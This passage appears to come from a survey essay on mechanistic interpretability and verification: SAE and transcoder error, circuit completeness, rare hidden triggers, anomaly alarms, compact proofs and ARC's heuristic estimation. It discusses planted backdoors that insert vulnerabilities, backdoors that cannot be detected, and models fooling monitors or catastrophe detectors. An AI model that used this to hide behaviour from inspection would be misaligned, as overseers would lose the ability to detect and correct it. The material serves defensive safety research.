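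In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much influence passes through error nodes in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Their best transcoder left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and around 40% in the hardest layers, near the middle of the model. They then built graphs for 100 prompts. The completeness score was 0.90, meaning that, averaged over the graph, 90% of a node's input came from somewhere other than error nodes. The replacement score was only 0.62, meaning that 62% of the influence on the answer started at the prompt rather than at an error node.

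The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because gaps compound along a path. If features account for 90% of the input at each of five steps, they account for only 59% of the path from end to end. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are much smaller models.

Neither score covers the attention patterns, which the graphs take as given. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that fires on text after "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns. Studying those patterns separately may not fill the gap. Sharkey and colleagues note that a single head can do several jobs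 and that the patterns can mislead.

#### Parts missing from a circuit

Researchers who look for a circuit keep the parts that matter on their test prompts, so they will discard a part that does nothing on those prompts. They can also discard a part that affects the output on those prompts. *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics 1* explains how this can happen when a part has the same non-zero value on every test prompt. Overwriting the part with zero damages the output, but overwriting it with its value from another test prompt changes nothing, so the circuit gets a very good score without it.

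One test looks for missing parts directly. Researchers remove the same set of parts, K, from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compare performance F on the task:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

In the small network from the previous section, where Y = A OR B, a researcher might propose A alone as the circuit. If the researcher removes A from both the circuit and the network when X is 1, the circuit outputs 0 but the network still outputs 1, because of B. This mismatch shows that the circuit is incomplete. To be sure that a circuit is complete, researchers would have to repeat this test for every subset K of its parts, and a circuit with 30 parts has over a billion subsets.

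*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) recommends combining two kinds of intervention, because each misses a different kind of connection. Noising means switching off one of two parts in a run where both are on. Denoising means switching on one of them in a run where both are off.

| Connection | Noising: switch A off, leave B on | Denoising: switch A on, leave B off |
|---|---|---|
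| Y = A OR B | Y stays 1, so A seems irrelevant | Y changes from 0 to 1 |
| Y = A AND B | Y changes from 1 to 0 | Y stays 0, so A seems irrelevant |

An OR connection missing from the explanation could matter a great deal. If a developer finds and trains away one route by which a model inserts vulnerabilities into code, a second route that can produce the same result will keep working.

### What researchers have found in the error

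In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the reconstruction error of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 from the activation x, using a linear map. If an SAE has failed to learn a feature, the feature's direction is still present in x, so a linear map should recover some of it. They could predict about half of the error, and over 90% of the variation in its size.

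The other half, which Engels and colleagues called nonlinear error, was harder to reduce. With the number of active features held fixed, it stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, and fell somewhat in other layers. When they trained a new SAE on the nonlinear error, it reconstructed its target less well than an SAE trained on the linear part, and its features were harder to interpret. Both differences were only about five percentage points. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They suspect that this part does not consist of missing features, in which case a larger dictionary might never capture it.

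Both kinds of error affected the model's output. When Engels and colleagues put either one back into the model, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of what they restored. An earlier result had suggested that reconstruction errors do more damage than random changes of the same size, but Engels and colleagues report that this effect disappeared in follow-up work that compared the errors with more realistic changes. So on ordinary text, a small error seems to have a small effect.

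Later work has mostly confirmed that the error is hard to eliminate. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) ran a similar analysis on SAEs trained on text from a single domain, and found that the error was smaller and more purely nonlinear. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why even an optimally trained SAE might leave out a real feature. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so adding a missing feature to an existing element may require a constant offset, which the training objective penalises. If the missing feature varies widely while the element is inactive, the penalty outweighs the improvement in reconstruction.

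The usual score, the share of variance explained, can also make the error look far smaller than it is. Models produce a few extreme values, known as massive activations, that depend little on the text. In some models, almost all the variance lies along the single direction these values create, so an SAE that reconstructs this direction well can score close to 100% while missing much of everything else. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Training the SAE with that direction removed cut this error by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

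#### Will larger dictionaries close the gap?

Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the size of their transcoder reduced the unexplained share by about 11%. The share followed a power law, proportional to m^(−0.16) for a dictionary of m features per layer. Halving it would therefore take a dictionary 76 times as large, and reducing it from 27% to 1% would take one about 900 million times as large. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the sizes they tested, and a better method might change the exponent. But reducing the share could also be harder than they suggest, since researchers at OpenAI found in 2024 that a power law fitted SAE error best with an added constant, which would remain however large the dictionary was.

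Larger SAEs don't use all their extra features for concepts that smaller SAEs missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that they may also learn narrower, composed concepts because this lets them use fewer features at a time.

### One input in a million

Researchers judge nearly all of these explanations by averages, and an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose an explanation matches a model exactly except on one input in a million, where its loss differs from the model's by up to 20 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A difference of 20 nats means that the two gave the next word probabilities that differ by a factor of nearly half a billion.) The average loss then moves by at most

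20 × 0.000001 = 0.00002 nats.

For comparison, Tigges and colleagues accepted a 2.9% rise in loss when they kept only the most active neurons. For a model with a loss of 2.0 nats, that is a rise of 0.058 nats, 2,900 times the 0.00002 nats from the rare input. The average loss would be the same whether the explanation got a Finnish proverb wrong on that input or missed a function that sends users' passwords to a stranger.

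Enlarging the test set is a slow way to find rare inputs. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three million random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one that occurs once in a million. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would receive about 100 such inputs daily. The tester could report the largest discrepancy instead of the average, but that would still cover only the inputs in the sample. Covering every input requires a proof, in which small errors compound from layer to layer.

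Training an SAE also minimises an average loss, so it is most likely to miss rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. The most common features were active about once in 16 inputs, and the rarest about once in 300,000. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. The artificial data may be harder or easier for an SAE than a real model's activations, but researchers can count the features an SAE missed only when the data is artificial.

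In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report similar evidence from a real model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimated that an SAE would need about a billion live features (ones that activate at least occasionally) to have a dedicated feature for a concept that appears once in a billion words. Their largest SAE had about 12 million. They also point out that several broader features can together represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to represent New York City.

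So the unexplained part is unlikely to be a random sample of what the model does. Rare things, such as a hidden trigger, are probably overrepresented in it.

### Why nobody can list the unused parts

Software engineers can find rare functions regardless of how often those functions run. Under DO-178C, they run the tests derived from the requirements and record which code runs. If the tests never run the line for van 4471, the engineers have to account for it. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement. If not, they remove the line or show that it cannot run in service.

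Testing a network does not produce a list of unused weights, because an ordinary transformer uses all its weights on every prompt. Mixture-of-experts models skip some blocks of weights, but each block handles a wide variety of inputs. An inspector could instead list the neurons that stayed inactive during testing. But inactivity alone is not suspicious, because a good model needs some neurons for obscure facts and rare languages.

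A hidden function may not need a neuron that stays inactive in testing. Suppose one neuron responds to the year 2024 and another to requests for code. Both fire often in testing, but never together, because all the coding prompts give the year as 2023. The neurons that react to the combination may also respond to other inputs, so they fire in testing. Qwen3-32B's neuron poles form more than five trillion pairs. Programs also respond to combinations of conditions, but the programmer writes these in the code, where a reviewer can read them.

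### Reasons to expect nothing harmful there

In ordinary training, no one is trying to hide anything, whereas someone had to type the line for van 4471. This is probably the best reason not to assume that models are full of secret functions. The 2024 trigger, for example, existed only because researchers put it there. But that example is weak evidence about other models, because researchers have no reliable way to search for triggers that nobody planted.

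Inspection is much harder if someone has deliberately hidden a function. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can hide behaviour in them that no efficient method will detect, even with full access to the weights. A buyer who distrusts the developer therefore cannot rely on inspecting the weights alone.

Ordinary training could also produce something similar without anyone intending it. Developers test a model, train away the bad behaviour they see, and test again, so any bad behaviour that survives is what their tests did not trigger. Outsiders can interfere with an honest developer's model too, by publishing web pages that end up in the training data or by searching for inputs that make the finished model misbehave.

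#### Is there room for it?

Complicated behaviour takes many neurons, which is another reason for optimism. A model that deceives its overseers through an hour of work has to keep track of what they know, decide what to tell them, and avoid contradicting itself. It would be surprising if all the neurons involved were in a small unexplained part of the computation. The finding that small errors have small effects on the loss is also a reason for optimism, at least for ordinary text.

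But Cammarata estimates that the poles researchers don't yet understand in Qwen3-32B could hold more than a thousand mechanisms the size of the 28-neuron one for addition.

Hidden behaviour can also reuse most of the computation behind a model's ordinary abilities. A model that can find vulnerabilities in other people's code already has the knowledge needed to insert them. To insert them only in 2024, it also needs a switch, and the equivalent switch in the speed limiter was a single `if`. The size argument is therefore strongest for behaviour that requires an ability the model uses for nothing else. It is weaker for deception, because a model that can write a good novel about a swindler already has most of the abilities deception requires.

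#### Alarms without explanations

Engineers often deal with an anomaly without explaining it. The van's limiter, for example, handles disagreement between its speed sensors without identifying the faulty one. An overseer could treat a model similarly, by detecting when it is processing something unusual and then refusing the request or calling for help.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested this idea with SAEs. An SAE learns to describe ordinary activations with few features, so unusual activations should need more features, or leave a larger error, or both. They combined the two signs in an "energy score":

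energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ f_i(x) log((1 − p_i) / p_i).

Here s is the median error on the SAE's training data, and p_i is the fraction of training examples on which feature i was active. The logarithm gives rare features more weight. It is 2.2 for a feature active on one example in ten and 6.9 for a feature active on one in a thousand.

To test the idea, Suresh and colleagues trained a small model on simple stories with no typos. When they then put a typo in every word, the model used nearly 30% more features. Llama 3.1 8B also used more features when given typos, and it performed worse. Typos in only 5% of the words in a set of exam questions lowered its score from 66.7% to 51.0%. Their method also flagged successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The scrambled malware request fits this pattern, because the large error that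 kept Anthropic's researchers from explaining the refusal would have been a good reason to look at the prompt more closely.

But typos are much more common than attacks. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million daily conversations trigger a hidden function, and that an alarm catches 99 of these but also goes off in 1% of harmless conversations. It would go off about a million times a day, and only 99 of those alarms would be real. A developer could have another model examine the million flagged conversations, which would take much less computation than examining all 100 million, but that model would need some way to recognise the 99.

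An alarm of this kind also works only if the hidden function causes unusual activity inside the model. A prompt that mentions 2024 and asks for code is ordinary, and the features for dates and programming are common, so the prompt's energy score might be normal.

Researchers can instead train a detector on examples of failure. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* describes a classifier that predicts whether a step in a model's reasoning is wrong from the structure of the model's attribution graphs. The structure was highly predictive, so a classifier can detect an error even if nobody has interpreted the graph's nodes. But the signs of error differed greatly between kinds of task. A developer would therefore probably need examples of each kind of failure, and there are no examples for a function that nobody has discovered.

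## Can an explanation be turned into a guarantee about the model?

A proof about a model would cover the inputs nobody has tried, where samples and alarms fall short. Hadad and colleagues could prove things only about small neighbourhoods of particular images, largely because a solver has to consider a huge number of cases when it has no information about how the network works. The van's reviewer knew how the speed limiter worked, and could check it at every speed by reading two lines of code. If researchers understood a network that well, they might also be able to prove a lot about it with little computing.

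*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the most exact attempt so far to turn an explanation into a guarantee, and was carried out on small transformers.

### A bound that a wrong explanation cannot inflate

The guarantee concerns a model's average score. Let x be an input drawn from a stated distribution, and let f be 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Gross and colleagues want to prove that

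E[f] ≥ b,

which means that the model's accuracy over the whole distribution is at least b. Any other score would do in place of accuracy, provided someone can define it exactly.

The proof has two parts. One is a computation, C, which reads the model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, which establishes that for every model M′ with the same architecture,

C(M′) ≤ the accuracy of M′.

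People have to find Q only once. For a particular model, a computer runs C on the weights to get b. Q is tiny compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in C.

Finding a C is easy if it doesn't have to be both useful and quick to run. A computation that always returns 0 is valid for every model and takes almost no computing. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but there are usually far too many inputs. An explanation of the model helps researchers find a C that returns more than 0 and takes less computing than running every input.

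They don't have to assume that the explanation is true. If they believe that a model works by copying a number when it actually does something else, Q still holds and C returns a low number. The tests of explanations described earlier don't protect against such mistakes.

For this to work, C has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues assume the unexplained part takes whatever values would do the most harm, rather than overwriting it with zeros or averages. They call this *pessimal ablation*. Suppose that on one input the explained part of a model puts the right answer 20 points ahead of its nearest rival, and the weights limit the effect of everything else to 3 points. The model must then be right. If the lead is only 2 points, C has to count the model's answer as wrong, even though it may well be right.

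### A transformer that finds the largest number

The main test case is a transformer that has to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four because that was the longest length at which they could still check every possible list, about 16.8 million (64⁴) in all. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the lists. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of all lists.

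They first worked out the mechanism in one copy by ordinary interpretability methods, then checked that the other 150 work the same way. At the last position in the list, the head gives each number a share of its attention. Each step up in a number's size multiplies its share by about 3.4 on average. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, in proportion to their shares.

Given the list 12, 50, 49, 20, the attention head gives about 77% of its attention to 50, about 23% to 49, and almost none to 12 and 20. A number with all the attention would end up about 22 points ahead of a typical rival, so here 50 gets roughly 17 points, 49 gets 5, and the model answers 50. A direct path from the last number in the list to the output skips the head, but it typically contributes only two or three points. The order of the list also hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed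 the part of the attention score that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

The copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6. That matters only if all four numbers in the list are that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

This is a good explanation by the standards of the field because it is short, holds for every copy, and identifies some of the inputs on which the model is likely to fail. The question is how much of the 99.92% anyone can prove with it.

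### What the shortcuts cost

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of C and ran them on all the copies. Here are some of them, with the accuracy that each guarantees on average.

| What C does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every list | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic proof: checks only lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 0.953 |
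| Sub-cubic proof: also treats small numbers as a group | 2^21 (2 million) | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic proof without the averaging step | 2^21 | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic proof with simplified attention scores | 2^22 (4 million) | 0.675 |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2^22 | 0.284 |
| Sub-cubic proof with a simplified direct path and the cruder limit | 2^21 | 0.0000034 |

The cubic proof is named for the number of combinations it checks, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64³ here). Gross and colleagues proved that, for this architecture, the model is right on a list if it is right on a certain set of lists with at most three different numbers each. For the list 12, 50, 31, 7, these are the lists that keep 50 as the maximum and 7 at the end, and fill the other places using only 50, 7 and one more number from the original, such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. The head's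 output is a weighted average of what it copies, so, roughly speaking, a mixture of 12 and 31 can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone.

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every list, but the accuracy it guarantees is 4.6 percentage points below a typical copy's actual accuracy. That gap is about 770,000 lists that the copy gets right but the proof can't confirm.

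To run in less than cubic time, C must never look at three numbers together, so the proof needs the whole explanation. Numbers well below the maximum get little attention, so C can assume the worst copying behaviour for all of them instead of checking each one.

The averaging step reduces a common source of looseness in the bound. Suppose C has to compute the smallest possible value of g(x, y) + h(y, z) but can handle only two variables at a time. If it minimises g and h separately, the minimum of g may occur at y = 3 and that of h at y = 40. No input has both values of y, so the sum of the two minima can be lower than the true minimum. When h depends mainly on y, C can get a tighter bound by adding the average of h over z to g and minimising only the small remainder separately. This change alone doubled the guarantee, from 0.349 to 0.702.

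The simplified attention scores use the explanation most directly. They form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. If the explanation were exactly right, all the rows would be the same, rising from left to right, and a single list of 64 values could replace the table. The explanation is very nearly right, since the table's main component is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Even so, the result is 0.675 or 0.284 depending on how carefully C limits the effect of the remainder.

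The guarantee in the last row is practically useless. It covers about 57 of the 16.8 million lists, whereas random guessing would get 262,144 right.

Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type and length, the bound measures the quality of an explanation. It was tighter for copies whose attention table was closer to a single component, which the explanation describes best. Between types, greater understanding goes with a looser bound, because researchers use it to skip more work, and skipping work loosens the bound. They use "unexplained dimensions" to count how much a proof still has to look up instead of explaining. The count falls from about a billion for checking every list to about 4,000 for the most compact proofs. That is still half the number of weights in the model, so a lot of the network goes into even these proofs unexplained.

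### Compared with testing

Gross and colleagues applied the same proofs to models that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, running the model on every list would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

The proof is impressive, but random testing would measure accuracy better. Ten thousand random lists would pin down the accuracy of the 20-number model to within a fraction of a percentage point, and Gross and colleagues estimated from a sample that the true figure is 99.5%. The proof is certain and a sampled estimate is only very probably right, but that difference hardly matters for an average.

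The proof's more important advantage is that C checks the inputs group by group. If C confirms that the model is right on every list whose maximum is 50 and whose other numbers are all below 40, nobody can find a list in that group that the model gets wrong. A random sample can't establish that. But an attacker would search the lists that C could not confirm, which make up more than a tenth of the total for the 20-number model.

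### Why small errors add up

Gross and colleagues report that the main obstacle is combining several approximations in one proof. The attention table is a product of smaller matrices. If C multiplies them out and then approximates the result by one component, the error is small. Approximating each smaller matrix without multiplying them out takes less computation, and each of those errors is also small. But C then has to allow for the worst case, in which the error in each matrix points in exactly the direction that the next matrix amplifies most. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

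A simpler calculation shows how fast the error can grow. Suppose a quantity passes through 100 steps, and an explanation gets each step wrong by 1%, either too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the final result is typically off by about 10%. But unless it can be ruled out that all the errors go the same way, a guarantee has to allow for a result that is 170% too high, since 1.01^100 is about 2.7.

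Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors cancel, so a better explanation may not supply one. Noise cancels because its parts are not aligned, and that is hard to prove about a particular set of weights.

This is discouraging for large models. Nobody has tried setting everything that a transcoder misses in a model such as Qwen3-8B to its most harmful value, but given what happened with a single attention head, it would be very surprising if any guarantee still held.

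### How far the proofs have got

The largest model in the original work has 12,608 weights and finds the largest of 10 numbers from a vocabulary of 128. The cubic proof guarantees that this model is at least 88.2% accurate, compared with 91.4% for the version with a vocabulary of 64. So even on the same task, the bound gets looser as the model grows.

Others have since used the method on different tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats it as a general way to grade any mechanistic explanation, because a good one should give a bound that is tight and takes little computation. It cites two further projects, from 2024 and 2025. The 2024 project, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as adding hours on a clock or working out the result of two successive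 shuffles of a pack of cards.

These tasks are more complex than finding a maximum, and the networks have MLP layers, which the transformers of Gross and colleagues lack. But five cards can be shuffled in only 120 ways, so a laptop could check a network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles almost instantly. The proof here tests the explanation and isn't needed to find out whether the network works.

As of late 2026, these still seem to be about the most complex tasks for which anyone has turned an explanation of a trained network into a proof of its overall accuracy. The networks have one layer of attention or one hidden layer, and the tasks have a mathematically defined right answer for every input. There is no comparable proof for a language model, even a small one.

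### Estimating without proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is trying to avoid the worst case altogether. Mathematicians often have a good idea whether something is true long before they can prove it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask what rule mathematicians follow when they make such guesses.

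Their main example is twin primes, which are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but we can estimate how many there are up to N. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 5,200 pairs, while the actual number is 8,169. Known corrections account for most of the gap. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number.

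The rule is to treat two things as independent unless there is a reason to think they are related. Estimates made this way can change, sometimes drastically. For example, the rule predicts about 5,200 pairs of primes one apart, but the estimate falls to a single pair, 2 and 3, once we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this into an algorithm. A program that checks proofs returns "don't know" until someone supplies a valid proof that a claim is true or false. A *heuristic estimator* would instead take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and always return a best guess. They list properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, it should accept ordinary proofs as arguments, and irrelevant arguments should not affect it. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all of these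 properties. They also don't expect each new valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. This matters for safety because a developer could present only the arguments that make a model look good.

When the rule is applied to a neural network, the estimator assumes that the parts the explanation leaves out are unrelated to each other, rather than that they combine to do the most harm. In the example with 100 steps, it would expect an error of about 10% instead of allowing for 170%. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest this as a way around compounding errors.

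The result, however, is no longer a guarantee. The presumption can miss something like the line in the speed limiter for van 4471, because an estimator that hasn't detected the line will treat a van's number as unrelated to its torque. Claiming that no such connection exists requires some reason to believe it, and the presumption supplies only a default.

#### Rare outputs

ARC's interest in such estimates comes mainly from events too rare to sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the task as estimating

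Pr[C(M(x)) = 1],

where x is a random input, M is the model, and C is now a formal test of the output. A tester with a few million samples will almost always count zero such outputs, whether the probability is one in ten billion or a billion times smaller. The experiments used a simple kind of event, in which a language model's most likely next word is one particular word. Jacob Hilton reports in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods that use the model's internals beat plain sampling. ARC then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory.

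The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *Competing with sampling* has an example of what understanding a model could add. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results would take about three million. Multiplying is valid only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

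*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses cleverer sampling to estimate probabilities in the same range, from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly likely given the one before, and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine stages with a one in ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion. At 100 million conversations a day, an event with that probability would happen about every ten days, so estimates in this range would be useful to a developer. However, the event the paper considers is a single word being the model's top prediction, which is much simpler than the model deceiving a user.

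#### Beating sampling on random networks

In May 2026 ARC published its clearest result so far, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives a method for estimating a network's average output without running the network on any input. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs, which is a bell curve in every direction, and calculates the distribution of activations after each layer. The full distribution can't be tracked, so the method keeps summary numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Each layer's multiplication by weights transforms the cumulants by a simple rule. For the non-linear step, the method uses a series and drops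 the small terms.

They compared this method with sampling, using the same amount of computation for each, on networks with 256 neurons in each layer. The method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also prove that, for wide enough networks of any fixed depth, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width, under some conditions on the network and the accuracy required.

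The advantage is largest for rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such event, giving an estimate of zero. The method remained the best of those compared down to probabilities of about one in 57 million.

Wu and colleagues used untrained networks with random weights, so the presumption of independence was about as close to true as it can be. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks left for later work. The Center has also started a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

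Still, the method addresses the problem that defeated Gross and colleagues, the combined effect of many small, unstructured errors. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part. Interpretability could then describe the structured part, and the estimator could handle the random part. It is difficult to know that the random part really is random. They expect this to require a record of the training for trained networks, and a record of how the network was chosen for networks that someone has chosen maliciously.

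#### Trained networks, but very small ones

Progress has been much slower on trained networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models. Several of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and one of these has 10 weights and handles lists of two. ARC's researchers found that it is wrong only when the two numbers are nearly equal, and that how close they must be depends on how closely two of the model's internal coefficients match. From that they calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is close to the measured rate.

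The largest model in the collection that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC also put a lot of work into a model with 432 weights, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten. It found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, and others that work out what the maximum would be if one of the numbers were missing. Using the same principle, ARC built a network by hand that reached 99% accuracy. But it could not use this understanding to predict the trained model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and it says that doing so would be a major breakthrough. A reader has since reported interpreting one of the models in *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, but ARC's challenge also asks for an accurate and computationally efficient estimate.

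ARC struggles with 432 weights while Gross and colleagues have guarantees for 12,608, partly because their standards differ. Gross and colleagues accept a bound several points below the true accuracy, and look up much of the network in the process, whereas ARC wants an estimate as close as a sample would give for the same amount of computing. Gross and colleagues' task, finding the largest number, is also probably easier than ARC's, finding the second largest, since attention already favours whichever item has the highest score.

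ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling. An early version of the conjecture was flawed because the explanation could simply state the answer, much as D1 restated the speed limiter's code. The current version requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network from one explanation of limited size.

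Such an explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read. ARC accepts this because an algorithm would read the explanation. If the programme succeeded, an inspector would get a probability that the model violates a requirement, but not a design for the model.

Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. In *Returning to ARC*, he says he is confident that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network. He notes that anyone can test GPT-5.6 on random maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can currently predict the number from its weights.

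### Which theorem should anyone prove?

Some researchers argue that interpretability should still aim for proof, but of smaller claims. Claims about a model's internals often cover all inputs, such as "this circuit never switches on that feature" or "no request gets past this check unless that feature is active." Testing samples can't establish such a claim, however many are tested, because a single exception would refute it. These researchers propose stating each claim for a limited set of inputs and having a solver either prove it or find a counterexample. Engineers do something similar with web browsers. They can prove that a particular routine never reads memory it shouldn't, although nobody can prove that the whole browser will never crash.

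This would be an advance on labelled graphs, and a counterexample would be useful even when the proof fails. It would also help with checking repairs. A developer who removes a mechanism for inserting vulnerabilities could use a solver to check whether any input in the set can still make the model insert one in another way.

The objection is that nobody can state the theorem people most want. The guarantee of Gross and colleagues needs an exact distribution of inputs and an exact score, and a general-purpose model has neither. "The largest number" has a definition, but there is none that a solver could use for "a working method for making a nerve agent" or "any request a member of the public might make", and a proof can't supply one.

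One of two ways to get an exact statement anyway is to let another model define the score. In ARC's plan, a "catastrophe detector" made of language models would judge each output, and the estimate would be of an exact quantity based on the detector's verdicts. But a model that can fool the detector would get a good estimate, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

The other way is to narrow the domain until it can be defined exactly. A developer might take 1,000 coding tasks, put each year from 2020 to 2040 into the prompt, and require the code to be equally secure whatever the year. This requirement is exact except for the word "secure", which a fixed set of automated checks could replace. But there are only 21,000 prompts, so the developer could run them all with the model's random choices switched off. That would be a proof by brute force, and it needs no interpretability. Properties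 of the output alone often don't need a proof about the model either. If an agent must never delete files outside one folder, an ordinary program can check each command before it runs, as the speed limiter does with the driver's requests.

So an explanation is most useful for proofs about domains that can be defined exactly but are too large to enumerate, and about properties that no simple filter can check. For example, a developer could prove that a feature for "this is a test" has no effect on a stated part of the output, for every prompt of up to 500 words from a fixed vocabulary. But almost all the prompts in such a domain are gibberish, so a bound that holds on average over them is of little use for real prompts. The claim would have to hold for every prompt in the domain, which is the hardest kind of claim to prove when errors compound.

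### What AI provers change

Until recently, one could also object that formal proof took too much work for any of this. Gross and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people had verified very few large software projects, none of them comparable to a large transformer, and gave this as a reason for choosing such a simple task. That objection is now much weaker, because in 2026 AI systems turned very long mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and extended formal verification to much more software.

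Finding Q took skilled people a long time, but an AI prover can now do much of that work and have a proof checker confirm the result. Q concerns exact numbers, while C runs on a computer that rounds them. Gross and colleagues left this gap open, and an AI prover could close it too. They tried 102 versions of C, and AI agents could try many thousands.

When agents label neurons, other agents may miss their errors. Compact proofs have the added benefit of avoiding this problem, because a wrong explanation can only lower the bound. This makes the bound harder to cheat than most other measures of an explanation's quality. A developer could therefore ask an untrusted AI to find the explanation with the highest bound, and would need to check only Q, the arithmetic in C, and the statement of the theorem.

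But an AI prover can't prove a bound that doesn't follow. If C replaces part of the network with its most harmful value, and the model would fail with that value in place, then 0.702 or 0.284 is the correct bound for that explanation, and a better prover will get the same number. Improving the bound requires explaining more of the network or using more computation. AI may help with explaining too, but that would be progress in interpretability, where the evidence so far is much less encouraging than in mathematics.

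The main obstacle is probably the lack of an argument like the one about lists with three different numbers that still works after dozens of layers with MLPs in between. The amount of computing is probably a smaller problem. For a one-layer attention model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and prompts of 100 words, the cubic proof would take something like 10¹⁹ operations, which a single modern AI chip could do in a few hours.

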